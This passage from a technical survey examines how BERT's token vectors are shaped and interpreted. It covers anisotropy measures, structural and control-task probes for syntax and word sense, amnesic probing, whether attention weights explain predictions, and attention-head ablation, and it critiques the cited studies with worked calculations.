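They take the vectors after the layer's second normalisation, and they write the normalisation without its learned scale and shift. Under that assumption, the entries of each vector have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a vector with d entries has a squared length of d. If c is the average cosine between different tokens, expanding the square gives

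I² = Σ‖x_i‖² + Σ_{i≠j} x_i · x_j = nd + n(n − 1)dc

and therefore

I = √(nd(1 + (n − 1)c)).

For example, the vectors (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) are perpendicular. Their sum is (2, 0, 0, −2), with a length of √8, as the formula predicts for n = 2, d = 4 and c = 0. For a text of 512 tokens in BERT-base, the formula gives these values:

| Average cosine | Cone index |
|---|---|
| 0 | 627 |
| 0.01 | 1,550 |
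| 0.1 | 4,526 |
| 0.5 | 10,043 |
| 1 | 14,189 |

The cone index is therefore a less convenient form of the average cosine. It rises steeply when the average cosine is small and slowly when the average cosine is large. It also depends on the length of the text, and with 128 tokens it can't exceed 3,547.

In a trained BERT, the learned shift b adds nb to the sum of the n token vectors. Suppose the normalised vectors have an average cosine of 0 and every entry of b is 0.2. With 512 tokens, the shift raises the index from 627 to 2,906 but raises the average cosine only to 0.04. The learned scale also affects the index, because it changes the lengths of the vectors. Each layer has its own scale and shift, so these may cause part of any difference between layers.

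Bonino and colleagues plot the index for one correctly classified RNA sequence. It increases through the layers, which they interpret as the network's inclination to select specific subspaces. One sequence can't show how typical this is, and the plot has no baseline. Tokens from 512 unrelated texts, with the average cosine of 0.506 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured in layer 11, would have an index of about 10,100 under the same formula. A high index therefore needn't reflect coherence within a particular sequence.

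Padding may be another problem. The model splits the gene for the virus's spike protein, about 3,800 bases long, into pieces of 12 bases that start 9 bases apart. That makes about 425 tokens, but the paper's input matrix has 512 rows. If the remaining rows are filler tokens and the sum includes them, their similarity to each other would raise the index.

### What the normality tests show

Bonino and colleagues also tested whether the 768 entries of the summed vector follow a normal distribution. They used the Lilliefors test, which fits a normal curve with the sample's own mean and standard deviation, then finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the curve. For 768 values, a gap above 0.032 fails the test at the usual 5% level. The summed vector failed in layers 1 to 4, with gaps of 0.060, 0.052, 0.033 and 0.040, and passed in layers 5 to 12, with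 gaps between 0.014 and 0.026. Most individual token vectors in the layers they show also passed.

Layer 3 failed by only 0.001, so the boundary between the failing and passing layers is less sharp than it sounds. Passing also means only that the test didn't detect a difference from a normal distribution, not that the entries are normal. Suppose 767 entries fit a normal curve perfectly and the last one is 10 standard deviations from the mean of the others. A normal distribution would practically never produce such a value, but the largest gap is only about 0.017, the same as in layers 5 and 8. The test could easily miss a rogue dimension of this size.

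If the odd entry is 20 standard deviations away, it inflates the fitted standard deviation enough to produce a gap of about 0.055, so a single outlier could cause a failure like those in layers 1 and 2. Bonino and colleagues attribute the failures to oversized bars at the ends of the histograms, which they take as a sign of strong directional selection in the early layers. The test statistic can't distinguish many moderately large entries from one very large one. The test also assumes that the 768 values are independent draws, but the entries of a single trained vector are not independent.

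Even if the entries were exactly normal, we would learn little about meaning from that. The test ignores which entry has which value, so shuffling the 768 entries gives the same result, although the shuffled vector would be useless to a classifier. Almost any vector, even one with a single nonzero entry, also looks normal after a random rotation of the axes, and applying the same rotation to every token vector leaves the cosines between them unchanged. Approximately normal entries suggest that no large group of coordinates stands out, but they don't show where the vector points or whether that direction helps to separate virus variants.

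### Word frequency and the training objective

BERT's word vectors are anisotropic before any attention takes place. Hadfield found that the vectors for the 29,528 usable vocabulary entries have an average length of 1.41. Their mean has a length of 0.94, and subtracting it reduces the average length to 1.18. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the average squared length should equal the squared length of the mean plus the average squared length after subtraction. Depending on which figure is wrong, the mean accounts for roughly 30% to 43% of the squared length.

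The vocabulary also contains 994 placeholders that don't occur in ordinary text. Their vectors have an average length of 1.161, and subtracting their mean reduces this to 0.125, so the vectors are almost identical.

The training objective offers an explanation. BERT reuses its input word vectors at the output, where it scores each word by the dot product of that word's vector with a vector h computed at the masked position. If the model gives a wrong word k probability p_k, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's output vector is p_k h, so a training step moves the word's vector slightly in the direction −h. Placeholders are always wrong answers, so these steps push them all away from the same vectors h. Rare words are almost always wrong answers and should drift in much the same way, while frequent words are often the right answer and get pulled back. Frequency and the training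 objective are therefore part of the same explanation, at least for the word vectors.

Bernas and colleagues looked at whether a token's frequency affects how much its vector moves during the later stages of training. For each token, they measured its vector's distance from its average position. In two families of text-generating models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, the correlation was about −0.2 for the model with 210 million parameters and 0.1 for the one with 610 million.

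Bernas and colleagues treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect, because the smallest and largest distances in the bigger model shift slightly in the expected direction. But the average distance in that model shifts the other way, so the evidence for encoders is weak. They suggest that masking half the tokens, or balancing the languages in the training data, might have weakened the effect, but they tested neither. How far a vector moves during training is also only indirectly related to how closely it aligns with others.

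### Attention and gradients

Word vectors don't explain why anisotropy grows in the later layers. Bernas and colleagues cite 2024 work by Godey and colleagues suggesting that anisotropy may be inherent in self-attention, whatever the training objective. But the averaging that causes rank collapse aligns tokens from different texts only if the texts' averages are similar.

Attention may raise the average cosine more specifically, by producing the rogue dimensions. If these are the same as Bondarenko and colleagues' outliers, BERT with clipped softmax should also have a much lower average cosine in layer 11. Measuring that cosine would test this explanation directly.

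Bernas and colleagues propose instead that training strengthens directions that are already prominent. They assume that the vectors near any point lie close to a smooth curved surface. A small step of size t along the surface moves only about t² away from the tangent plane, so the vectors vary mostly within that plane. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of error signals and input vectors, so it should also lie mostly in the plane. The updated weights then respond more to those directions, which could produce a feedback loop.

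To test this, they found the main directions of variation in each model's vectors from the first 30% of training. They then compared the squared size of the gradient along those directions with its squared size along an equal number of perpendicular ones. In EuroBERT-610m, the ratio was between 11 and 69 early in training, depending on the layer. Late in training, it was 256 at the output of the first layer but 1.6 at the input of the last. The alignment was generally weaker in the encoders than in the text generators.

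A high ratio is weak evidence for the feedback loop, because the way the gradient is computed almost guarantees one. Even if the error signals were pure noise and training had no tendency to make the vectors more anisotropic, the expected squared gradient along any direction would be proportional to the variance of the vectors in that direction. A direction with 20 times the variance would get 20 times the expected squared gradient. Bernas and colleagues also subtract the mean first, so their test concerns how the vectors vary around it. The high average cosine that Ethayarajh reported depends on the mean itself, and explaining it would require showing that the updates enlarge the component shared by all tokens.

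## Which subspaces carry syntax and word meaning?

Measures of anisotropy and dimension describe how token vectors spread out. To learn what information the directions hold, researchers train probes, which are small models that predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from BERT's vectors. If a probe needs only a few directions to predict the property, those directions and their weighted sums form a subspace that holds information about it, at least in a form the probe can use.

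### A parse tree as a set of distances

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "She gave him books", "she", "him" and "books" all depend on "gave". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so it is 1 for "she" and "gave" and 2 for "she" and "him". The distances between all pairs of words determine which words are linked, but not the direction of the links.

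Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's vectors contain these distances. Their structural probe is a single matrix B. They trained it on parsed newspaper sentences, without changing BERT, to bring

‖(x_i − x_j)B‖²

as close as possible to the tree distance for every pair of words in a sentence. To parse a new sentence, they compute these squared distances and connect all the words by the set of links with the smallest total. A second probe estimates each word's depth in the tree from ‖x_iB‖², which gives the direction of the links.

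| Source of the word vectors | Links found (%) | Correlation with tree distance | Top word found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input vectors, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Weighted averages of those vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained recurrent network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
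| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

About half of the links in English join neighbouring words, so simply linking each word to the next finds 48.9% of them. The untrained network is a stronger baseline because its vectors mix word identity with word order, and BERT-base scores 20 points higher than it does. But the untrained network uses ELMo's design, so the table doesn't show how an untrained BERT would do.

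The probe may also understate how much a simple model can extract. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* found that a conventional parser with equally few weights did better than the probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. Hewitt and Manning were testing a narrower claim, that a single linear map gives the distances between all pairs of words.

The map needs few dimensions. Accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 or 128 columns, out of a possible 768 or 1,024. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses 64 for current language models. The size of BERT's attention heads doesn't seem to explain this, because ELMo has no attention heads and needed about as many dimensions.

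### Why squared distance fits trees

Hewitt and Manning got better results with squared distance than with plain distance, but left the reason as an open question. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) offers a geometric explanation. Each link in the tree has its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others. The top word is at the origin, and every other word is at the sum of the vectors on its path from the top.

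| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| "gave" | (0, 0, 0) |
| "she" | (1, 0, 0) |
| "him" | (0, 1, 0) |
| "books" | (0, 0, 1) |

The difference between "she" and "him" is (1, −1, 0), whose squared length is 2, the correct tree distance. If we add "old" before "books", we need a fourth dimension, and "old" goes to (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between "she" and "old" is then (1, 0, −1, −1), whose squared length is 3, which matches the three links on the path from "she" through "gave" and "books" to "old". The same works for any tree. When we subtract one word's vector from another's, the shared part of their paths from the root cancels. This leaves one perpendicular unit step for each of the m links between the words, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of the difference is m.

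Plain distance can match tree distance exactly only when the tree has no branches, so it fails even for the four-word sentence. "She" and "him" would each have to be at distance 1 from "gave" and at distance 2 from each other, which is possible only if "gave" lies exactly halfway between them. "Gave" would also have to lie halfway between "she" and "books", which would put "him" and "books" at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. The best compromise puts the other three words 120 degrees apart around "gave", each √3 ≈ 1.73 from the other two.

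Coenen and colleagues extend this to other powers of distance. Among k unit vectors, at least two are no more than √(2 + 2/(k − 1)) apart, and this limit falls towards √2 as k grows. If distance to the power 1.5 had to equal tree distance, any two words that depend on the same word would need to be 1.59 apart, but with five such words the limit is 1.58. Every power below 2 fails in this way for some tree, while powers above 2 work for all trees, so 2 is the smallest suitable power but not the only one.

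A tree with n words needs n − 1 dimensions in this construction, so 64 dimensions are enough for a sentence of up to 65 words. Few newspaper sentences are longer, which might be why larger probes didn't help and why ELMo and BERT needed similar numbers of dimensions.

A network could come close to this arrangement without keeping track of which directions it has used, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If each link is a random Gaussian vector with an expected squared length of 1 in d dimensions, the squared distance across m links has a mean of m and a standard deviation of m√(2/d). For four links, that standard deviation is about 0.18 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.71 in 64. Coenen and colleagues give √(m/2d), up to notation, which is roughly the standard deviation of the unsquared distance.

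In BERT-large, the average squared length of a link after Hewitt and Manning's map should be 1, but it varies with the type of dependency, from about 1.2 for verb particles to 2.5 for passive auxiliaries. The recovered tree can still be correct, because it depends only on which links are shorter than the alternatives.

### Reading relations from attention weights

Coenen and colleagues also looked for grammar in the attention matrices. Single heads do well on only a few grammatical relations, so the researchers combined all 144 heads in BERT-base. For each pair of words, they listed the attention weight that each head assigns from the first word to the second, and trained linear classifiers on these lists.

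One classifier was right 85.8% of the time when deciding whether two words are linked, with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. Chance is 50%, but a rule based on distance alone would do much better. For example, a 25-word sentence has 24 links and 276 unlinked pairs. About 49% of links join neighbours, so only about 12 of the unlinked pairs are neighbours. Calling only neighbours linked would then be right about 72% of the time on a balanced sample. BERT's previous-token and next-token heads make this rule easy to learn, so the attention weights probably add about 14 points, or less compared with a better distance rule.

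The other classifier received only linked pairs and had to name which of 30 relations linked each pair. It was right 71.9% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common relation would have been right 12% of the time. It identified 97% of the objects of prepositions and 95% of determiners, but only 8% of auxiliaries and 17% of negations. Yet the negation linking "not" to "good" may matter most to the label of a sentence like "The film was not good".

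### Separating the senses of a word

A word like "die" has several senses, and BERT gives each occurrence its own vector. Coenen and colleagues averaged the vectors for each sense in a corpus with labelled senses, then assigned new occurrences to the sense with the nearest average. With vectors from the final layer of BERT-base, this method had an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense.

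They then trained a linear map to bring occurrences of the same word sense closer together and push different senses apart, and compared it with random maps of the same size.

| Dimensions after the map | Accuracy, trained map (%) | Accuracy, random map (%) | Advantage of the trained map (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
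| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

Coenen and colleagues conclude that a low-dimensional subspace may contain the information about word sense. But a random projection to 128 dimensions does almost as well as a trained one, because random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. These results show that the information survives compression. To show that it lies in one particular subspace, they would have to remove that subspace and check that the remaining dimensions no longer separate the senses.

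Another of their experiments shows that context can shift a word's vector toward the wrong sense. They used "and" to join about 25,000 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". Joining the sentences raised the share of occurrences whose vectors were closer to the wrong sense from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding an unrelated sentence had no such effect, so the second use of the word seems to be responsible.

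### Are syntax and meaning in separate dimensions?

Coenen and colleagues suggest that the maps for syntax and word sense use perpendicular subspaces. Their evidence is that the singular values of the product of the two matrices fall to zero faster than those of either matrix. This would also happen if the subspaces were identical. For example, if both maps were the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0.5 and 0.1, their product would have singular values of 1, 0.25 and 0.01.

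Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, compared syntax and word meaning more directly. Any structural probe is equivalent to rotating the vectors and then scaling each dimension separately. They trained several probes on BERT-large with one shared rotation, so the probes could differ only in how they scaled each dimension. One pair of probes predicted distance and depth in the dependency tree, and another pair predicted them in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific, with "animal" above "dog".

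The syntax probes used 126 dimensions for distance and 62 for depth, with 48 in common. Neither shared any dimensions with the WordNet probes. For the WordNet depth probe, which used only 20 dimensions, this could be chance, since random sets of 126 and 20 dimensions out of 1,024 would share only about 2.5 on average. The lack of overlap with the WordNet distance probe is more convincing if that probe used 263 dimensions, as it did when trained alone, because its expected overlap with the syntax distance probe would then be about 32.

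The WordNet task doesn't test word senses in context. Limisiewicz and Mareček looked up each noun or verb by its dictionary form, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise its depth. They did check for memorisation with randomly generated trees, where the correlation with distance was 0.22, compared with 0.84 for real dependency trees. That rules out memorising whole sentence structures, but not memorising the WordNet depth of each word.

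### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this kind of memorisation. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag the same in all contexts. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Their experiments used ELMo, not BERT.

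| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large one learns random tags nearly as well. For dependency links, the control task attaches each word at random to itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence. A probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on this task (93.0%) than on real links (92.3%).

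Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer has slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to the words themselves.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks, which give each word a random tag, as a baseline for probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the vectors help a probe predict even these tags, because each tag depends only on the word's identity, which the vectors contain. High accuracy on random tags may therefore reflect information in the vectors as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. Low selectivity is a reason to check whether word identity explains the result, but it doesn't prove that grammatical information is missing.

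This check would help with a recent layer-by-layer study of BERT-base. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, collected 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four sentence patterns:

- resultative ("She painted the wall red")
- caused motion ("He pushed the cart into the garage")
- ditransitive ("She gave him a book")
- the *way* construction ("He fought his way to the top")

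The [CLS] vectors for the four patterns separated most clearly in layer 4. Linear probes on [CLS], the subject, the verb or the object had accuracy near chance (25%) in layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2 onwards. Liu and Wu also compared the attention each word receives across the four patterns. Attention to the object differed most, especially in layers 4 to 7, followed by attention to the verb.

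They interpret this as BERT forming abstract representations of the patterns, but a probe could identify much of the pattern from individual words. Every sentence of the fourth type contains "way", and half of the ditransitive examples come from a search that required a pronoun after the verb. They report no control task and no comparison with a classifier that uses only the words. The 25% accuracy at layer 1 is also odd. If "way" counts as the object, a probe on the object should classify all 200 sentences of the fourth type correctly even at that layer. Guessing would get a third of the others right, bringing its accuracy to 50%.

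### Removing a subspace

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Stanford NLP's introduction to Hewitt and Manning's method, notes that a probe tests only whether it can extract a property from the vectors. Even a selective probe therefore doesn't show that BERT uses that property.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) went further by deleting a linguistic property from BERT's vectors and checking whether its predictions got worse. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech from BERT-base's final vectors. They then removed the directions the classifier relied on and trained a new classifier on what remained, repeating this until no classifier did better than guessing the most common label. They passed the resulting vectors to BERT's output step, which predicts the word at each position. As a control, they removed the same number of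 random directions.

The table gives results for ordinary, unmasked text, where the intact model is right about 94% of the time.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
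| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can find but the output step doesn't need. Probes detect them well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing them at the output step doesn't reduce accuracy. With masked words, removing them from the middle layers did reduce accuracy, so BERT may use them earlier.

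Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy for a property and the damage from removing that property. This result adds little to the example of phrase boundaries because they tested only six properties, and a rank correlation across six points must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

For dependency relations, the method leaves only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random does almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage, leaving an accuracy of 4.7%, compared with 8.7% for the method itself. The paper then tested two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the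 average for all the others. LEACE removes all the information about the labels that a linear classifier could use, while changing the vectors as little as possible.

Both methods needed to remove only 41 directions for dependency relations. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, but stayed at about 94% when 41 random directions were removed. The output step therefore seems to depend on these directions, but the loss is 7 to 15 points rather than the original 87.

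Whether the lost information was grammatical is less clear. In unmasked text, the model only has to return a word it has already seen, and knowing a word's grammatical role helps a lot in identifying it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct grammatical labels back, retrained the output step and recovered an accuracy of about 97%. They take this as evidence that they had removed little else. But the label "determiner" leaves only a few candidate words, so it could also make up for lost information about the word itself.

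Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe scores predict grammatical ability in 32 models, including encoders such as RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The models were given pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The guests … donate" and "The guests … donates", and passed if they gave the correct sentence the higher probability. Structural probe scores explained only about 5% of the differences between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. In three of four difficult sentence types, most models showed only 40% to 60% agreement between whether the probe found the decisive link and whether the model was correct.

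Most of the models had similar probe scores and similar grammar scores, so a correlation between the two is hard to detect. The comparison of individual sentences avoids this problem and gives a better reason to doubt that a tree recovered by a probe explains a model's choice.

### Function words and open-class words

Removing grammatical information hurts BERT's predictions of some words much more than others. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech from the vectors of masked words, BERT's accuracy at predicting those words fell from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. After the removal, BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, for example "rotate" instead of "and".

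In *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026) grouped the words of an English web corpus by part of speech, length, position, distance from the word they depend on and number of dependents. In each layer of BERT and GPT-2, they measured how evenly each group's vectors spread over directions and how many dimensions they fill. In both models, the vectors of open-class words (such as nouns and verbs), longer tokens and predicates with several dependents spread more evenly and filled more dimensions than those of short function words and modifiers that come before the word they modify.

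Domenichelli and colleagues attribute this to richer meaning and a more central role in the sentence, but vocabulary size could also explain part of it. A sample of determiners consists mostly of "the" and "a", so its vectors gather around a few centres, while a sample of nouns contains hundreds of different words. One could separate the two explanations by comparing groups with equal numbers of distinct words, or by comparing many occurrences of a single noun with many occurrences of "the".

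## Do attention weights or single heads account for the label an encoder assigns?

An attention map can suggest why an encoder assigned a label, but it doesn't show whether the attention affected that label. For example, [CLS] may attend mostly to "dull" in a review labeled negative, whether or not that attention contributed to the label. To find out, researchers have tried changing the attention weights and removing whole heads.

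### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, attending to very different words should change the prediction. For each text, they searched for the attention weights that differed most from the model's own while changing the output by no more than a small amount. For many texts, they found very different weights that gave essentially the same output.

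Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that the dispute concerned recurrent networks with a single layer of attention. These experiments did not involve BERT. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and produces a vector at each word. The attention layer averages these vectors, and a classifier reads the average.

In such a model, other attention weights that give the same prediction are easy to find. If there are two labels and the classifier is linear, the prediction depends only on the weighted average Σ a_i s_i, where a_i is the attention weight of word i and s_i is the score the classifier would give that word's vector alone. If four words have scores of −3, 0, 3 and 0, the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 give an average of 0.9. The weights 0.34, 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01 give the same average. In a text of 20 words, the weights have to satisfy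 only two equations, one for the average score and one for their sum, so they can vary in 18 independent ways.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its attention with the same parameters for every text. Jain and Wallace also hadn't measured how much attention varies between ordinary trained models, so it was hard to judge how unusual the alternatives were. The 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds had similar attention weights, which is some evidence of how little attention varies in BERT.

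According to Brunner and colleagues' summary, Wiegreffe and Pinter also found alternative attention weights easily, but these did worse on a simple diagnostic task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained recurrent networks to keep their predictions while changing their attention. This worked for text classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The number of possible outputs can't fully explain these failures. Question answering has many, which leaves less room for alternatives, but the sentence-pair task usually has only three labels.

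The two sides also mean different things by "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one. A calculator that adds 3 and 4 to get 7 has used 3 and 4, even though 5 and 2 would give the same result. The claim that the label would have changed if the model had attended to other words is stronger, and alternative weights that produce the same label can refute it.

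### Why a head's output does not determine its attention

Brunner and colleagues proved a related result for BERT. In a text of 512 tokens, each token has a row a of 512 weights in a head's attention matrix, and the head's output for that token is aV, which has 64 entries. Adding a row of changes ã to a leaves the output the same if ãV = 0, which is 64 equations. The new weights still sum to 1 if the entries of ã sum to 0, which adds one more equation. With 512 unknowns and 65 equations, there are at least 447 independent solutions. The rest of the network receives only the head's output, so none of these changes can affect the label.

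The new weights also have to stay positive. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough multiple of any ã is allowed. Brunner and colleagues calculate how large the multiple of a given ã can get before a weight reaches zero.

How much the weights can change in this way depends on the row. In the earlier four-token example, the value vectors are (2, 0) for [CLS], (−4, 2) for "not", (6, 2) for "good" and (0, 0) for [SEP]. The solutions to the equations are the multiples of (5, 1, −1, −5). Adding 0.09 times this vector to the first row below gives the second.

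| | [CLS] | "not" | "good" | [SEP] | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Alternative weights | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.05 | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Effective attention | −0.030 | 0.274 | 0.126 | 0 | (−0.4, 0.8) |

The first row suggests that the head mostly attends to [SEP], and the second that it mostly attends to [CLS]. Non-uniqueness is less of a problem when "not" already has most of the weight. For example, if the original weights are 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the weight on "not" can only vary between 0.68 and 0.72, because a larger change would make another weight negative.

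The argument also holds only for long texts. With 65 tokens or fewer, there are at least as many equations as unknowns, so the head's output normally determines its attention weights fully. Most single sentences, including those in SST-2, are shorter than this. The viral genes that Bonino and colleagues classified have about 425 tokens, so each row of attention weights can change in at least 360 independent ways without changing the head's output.

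Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of each attention row that V cancels. The remainder, shown in the table as effective attention, is the same for both rows of weights. They computed it for BERT-base on Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens. Effective attention resembled the original weights less as the texts got longer, and it lacked their peak at [SEP] in the middle layers. This fits the finding that [SEP] has short value vectors.

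Effective attention is the row with the smallest sum of squares among all the rows that give the same output. Choosing that row is a convention, so effective attention is not the true attention behind the weights. It can also be negative, as it is for [CLS] in the table, even though both sets of actual weights are positive there.

### Can a head produce the alternative weights?

A head computes its attention weights from queries and keys with 64 entries each, so its score matrix has a rank of at most 64, however long the text is. This restricts the weights it can produce. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the earlier proof had left out this limit.

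They trained a one-layer encoder to classify film reviews and sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 random alternative sets of non-negative attention weights that left the head's output unchanged. They then took logarithms to recover the scores behind each set, allowing for the constant that can be added to any row without changing the softmax. Every alternative required scores with a rank above 64, which is more than the head can produce.

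Reachable alternatives may still exist. Leaving aside constants along rows, the score matrices of rank 64 for a text of n tokens form a set with 64(2n − 65) dimensions. Keeping the head output fixed imposes 64n equations, which in general leaves 64(n − 65) dimensions. For 512 tokens that is 28,608, compared with 512 × 447 = 228,864 without the rank limit, so the limit removes seven eighths of the dimensions. Random alternatives almost never satisfy the rank limit because those that do form a lower-dimensional set within the full space of alternatives.

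By the same count, queries and keys with 32 entries would leave no freedom. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend smaller keys for this reason. In their tests, smaller keys did not reduce accuracy, and keys with a single entry did better than keys with 64 on all ten classification datasets. On the film reviews, accuracy was 0.884 with one entry and 0.803 with 64. These were one-layer models trained from scratch, so the result may not hold for BERT.

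A trained head has less freedom still, because it uses the same weights for every text. Its query and key weights and query bias contain 98,368 numbers, or 94,272 after removing 4,096 that are redundant. Each text of 512 tokens imposes 512 × 64 = 32,768 equations, so three such texts are normally enough to rule out any continuous change to the weights that alters the attention but not the head's output. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, because an alternative attention pattern found for one text would usually require a head that behaves differently on others.

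But a model's head outputs can change while the labels it assigns stay the same. Brunner and colleagues cite 2019 work by Pruthi and colleagues, who manipulated models with self-attention to produce different attention patterns with very little loss of accuracy.

### Words mix before the last layer

In later layers, the vector at the position of "dull" also contains information from other words, so a head's attention weights would not show which words its output depends on, even if the weights were unique.

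Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing on 408 sentence pairs from MRPC, the paraphrase dataset. For each token vector in each layer, they computed the size of its gradient with respect to every input token. The input token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total gradient size after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The pairs had 58 tokens on average, so an even split would give each token 1.7%. The token at the same position therefore contributed much more than average, but in the last two layers another token contributed more than it did in 30% of cases.

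In the last layer, applying a trained linear map to a mixed vector and picking the nearest input vector in the same text still identified the right token 93% of the time. A vector can thus identify "dull" even when most of its content depends on the rest of the text. If [CLS] attends to that position, it may be using the word, the context or both.

### Removing heads

Ablation tests the effect of removing heads, so it doesn't require interpreting weights. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave each head in fine-tuned BERT models an importance score and removed the least important heads first. Without a noticeable effect on accuracy, they could remove up to 60% of the heads (about 86 of 144) on SST-2 and up to 50% on MRPC and on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

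Kovaleva and colleagues gave selected heads uniform attention weights, so that each head passed on the average value vector. This tests whether a head's attention pattern matters while leaving the head in place. Performance improved for some heads and tasks.

Such gains could mean that a head interferes with the task, but they could also be luck. MRPC's validation set has only 408 pairs. If changing a head alters eight predictions, each as likely to become right as wrong, the chance that at least seven become right is 9/256, or 3.5%. Among 144 heads, about five would then show a net gain of six or more correct answers, or at least 1.5 percentage points, by chance. A gain for the best head is therefore weak evidence that the head interferes, unless the gain also appears on new data.

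A head can also contribute to the label even if removing it alone doesn't change the label. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive when its score is above 0. Two heads each add 3 to the score, and everything else adds −2, for a total of 4. Removing one head lowers the score to 1, so the review is still labeled positive. Removing both lowers it to −2, which changes the label. Testing one head at a time would suggest that neither contributes.

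*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) discusses this problem and the related problem that some heads take over a function only when others are missing. An ablated model may therefore work differently from the original even if it performs equally well.

Setting a head's output to zero can also make the head seem more important than it is. Like removing the residual connections, it gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, which may lower accuracy even if the head's information didn't matter. Kadem and Zheng note that replacing the output with its average over many texts reduces this problem but does not remove it.

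Accuracy over a whole dataset is also weak evidence about individual labels. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of texts can disagree on up to 20% of them. A pruned BERT may therefore match the original's accuracy but label some texts differently, so explaining a particular label requires checking whether pruning changed it.

### Can one head be followed to the label?

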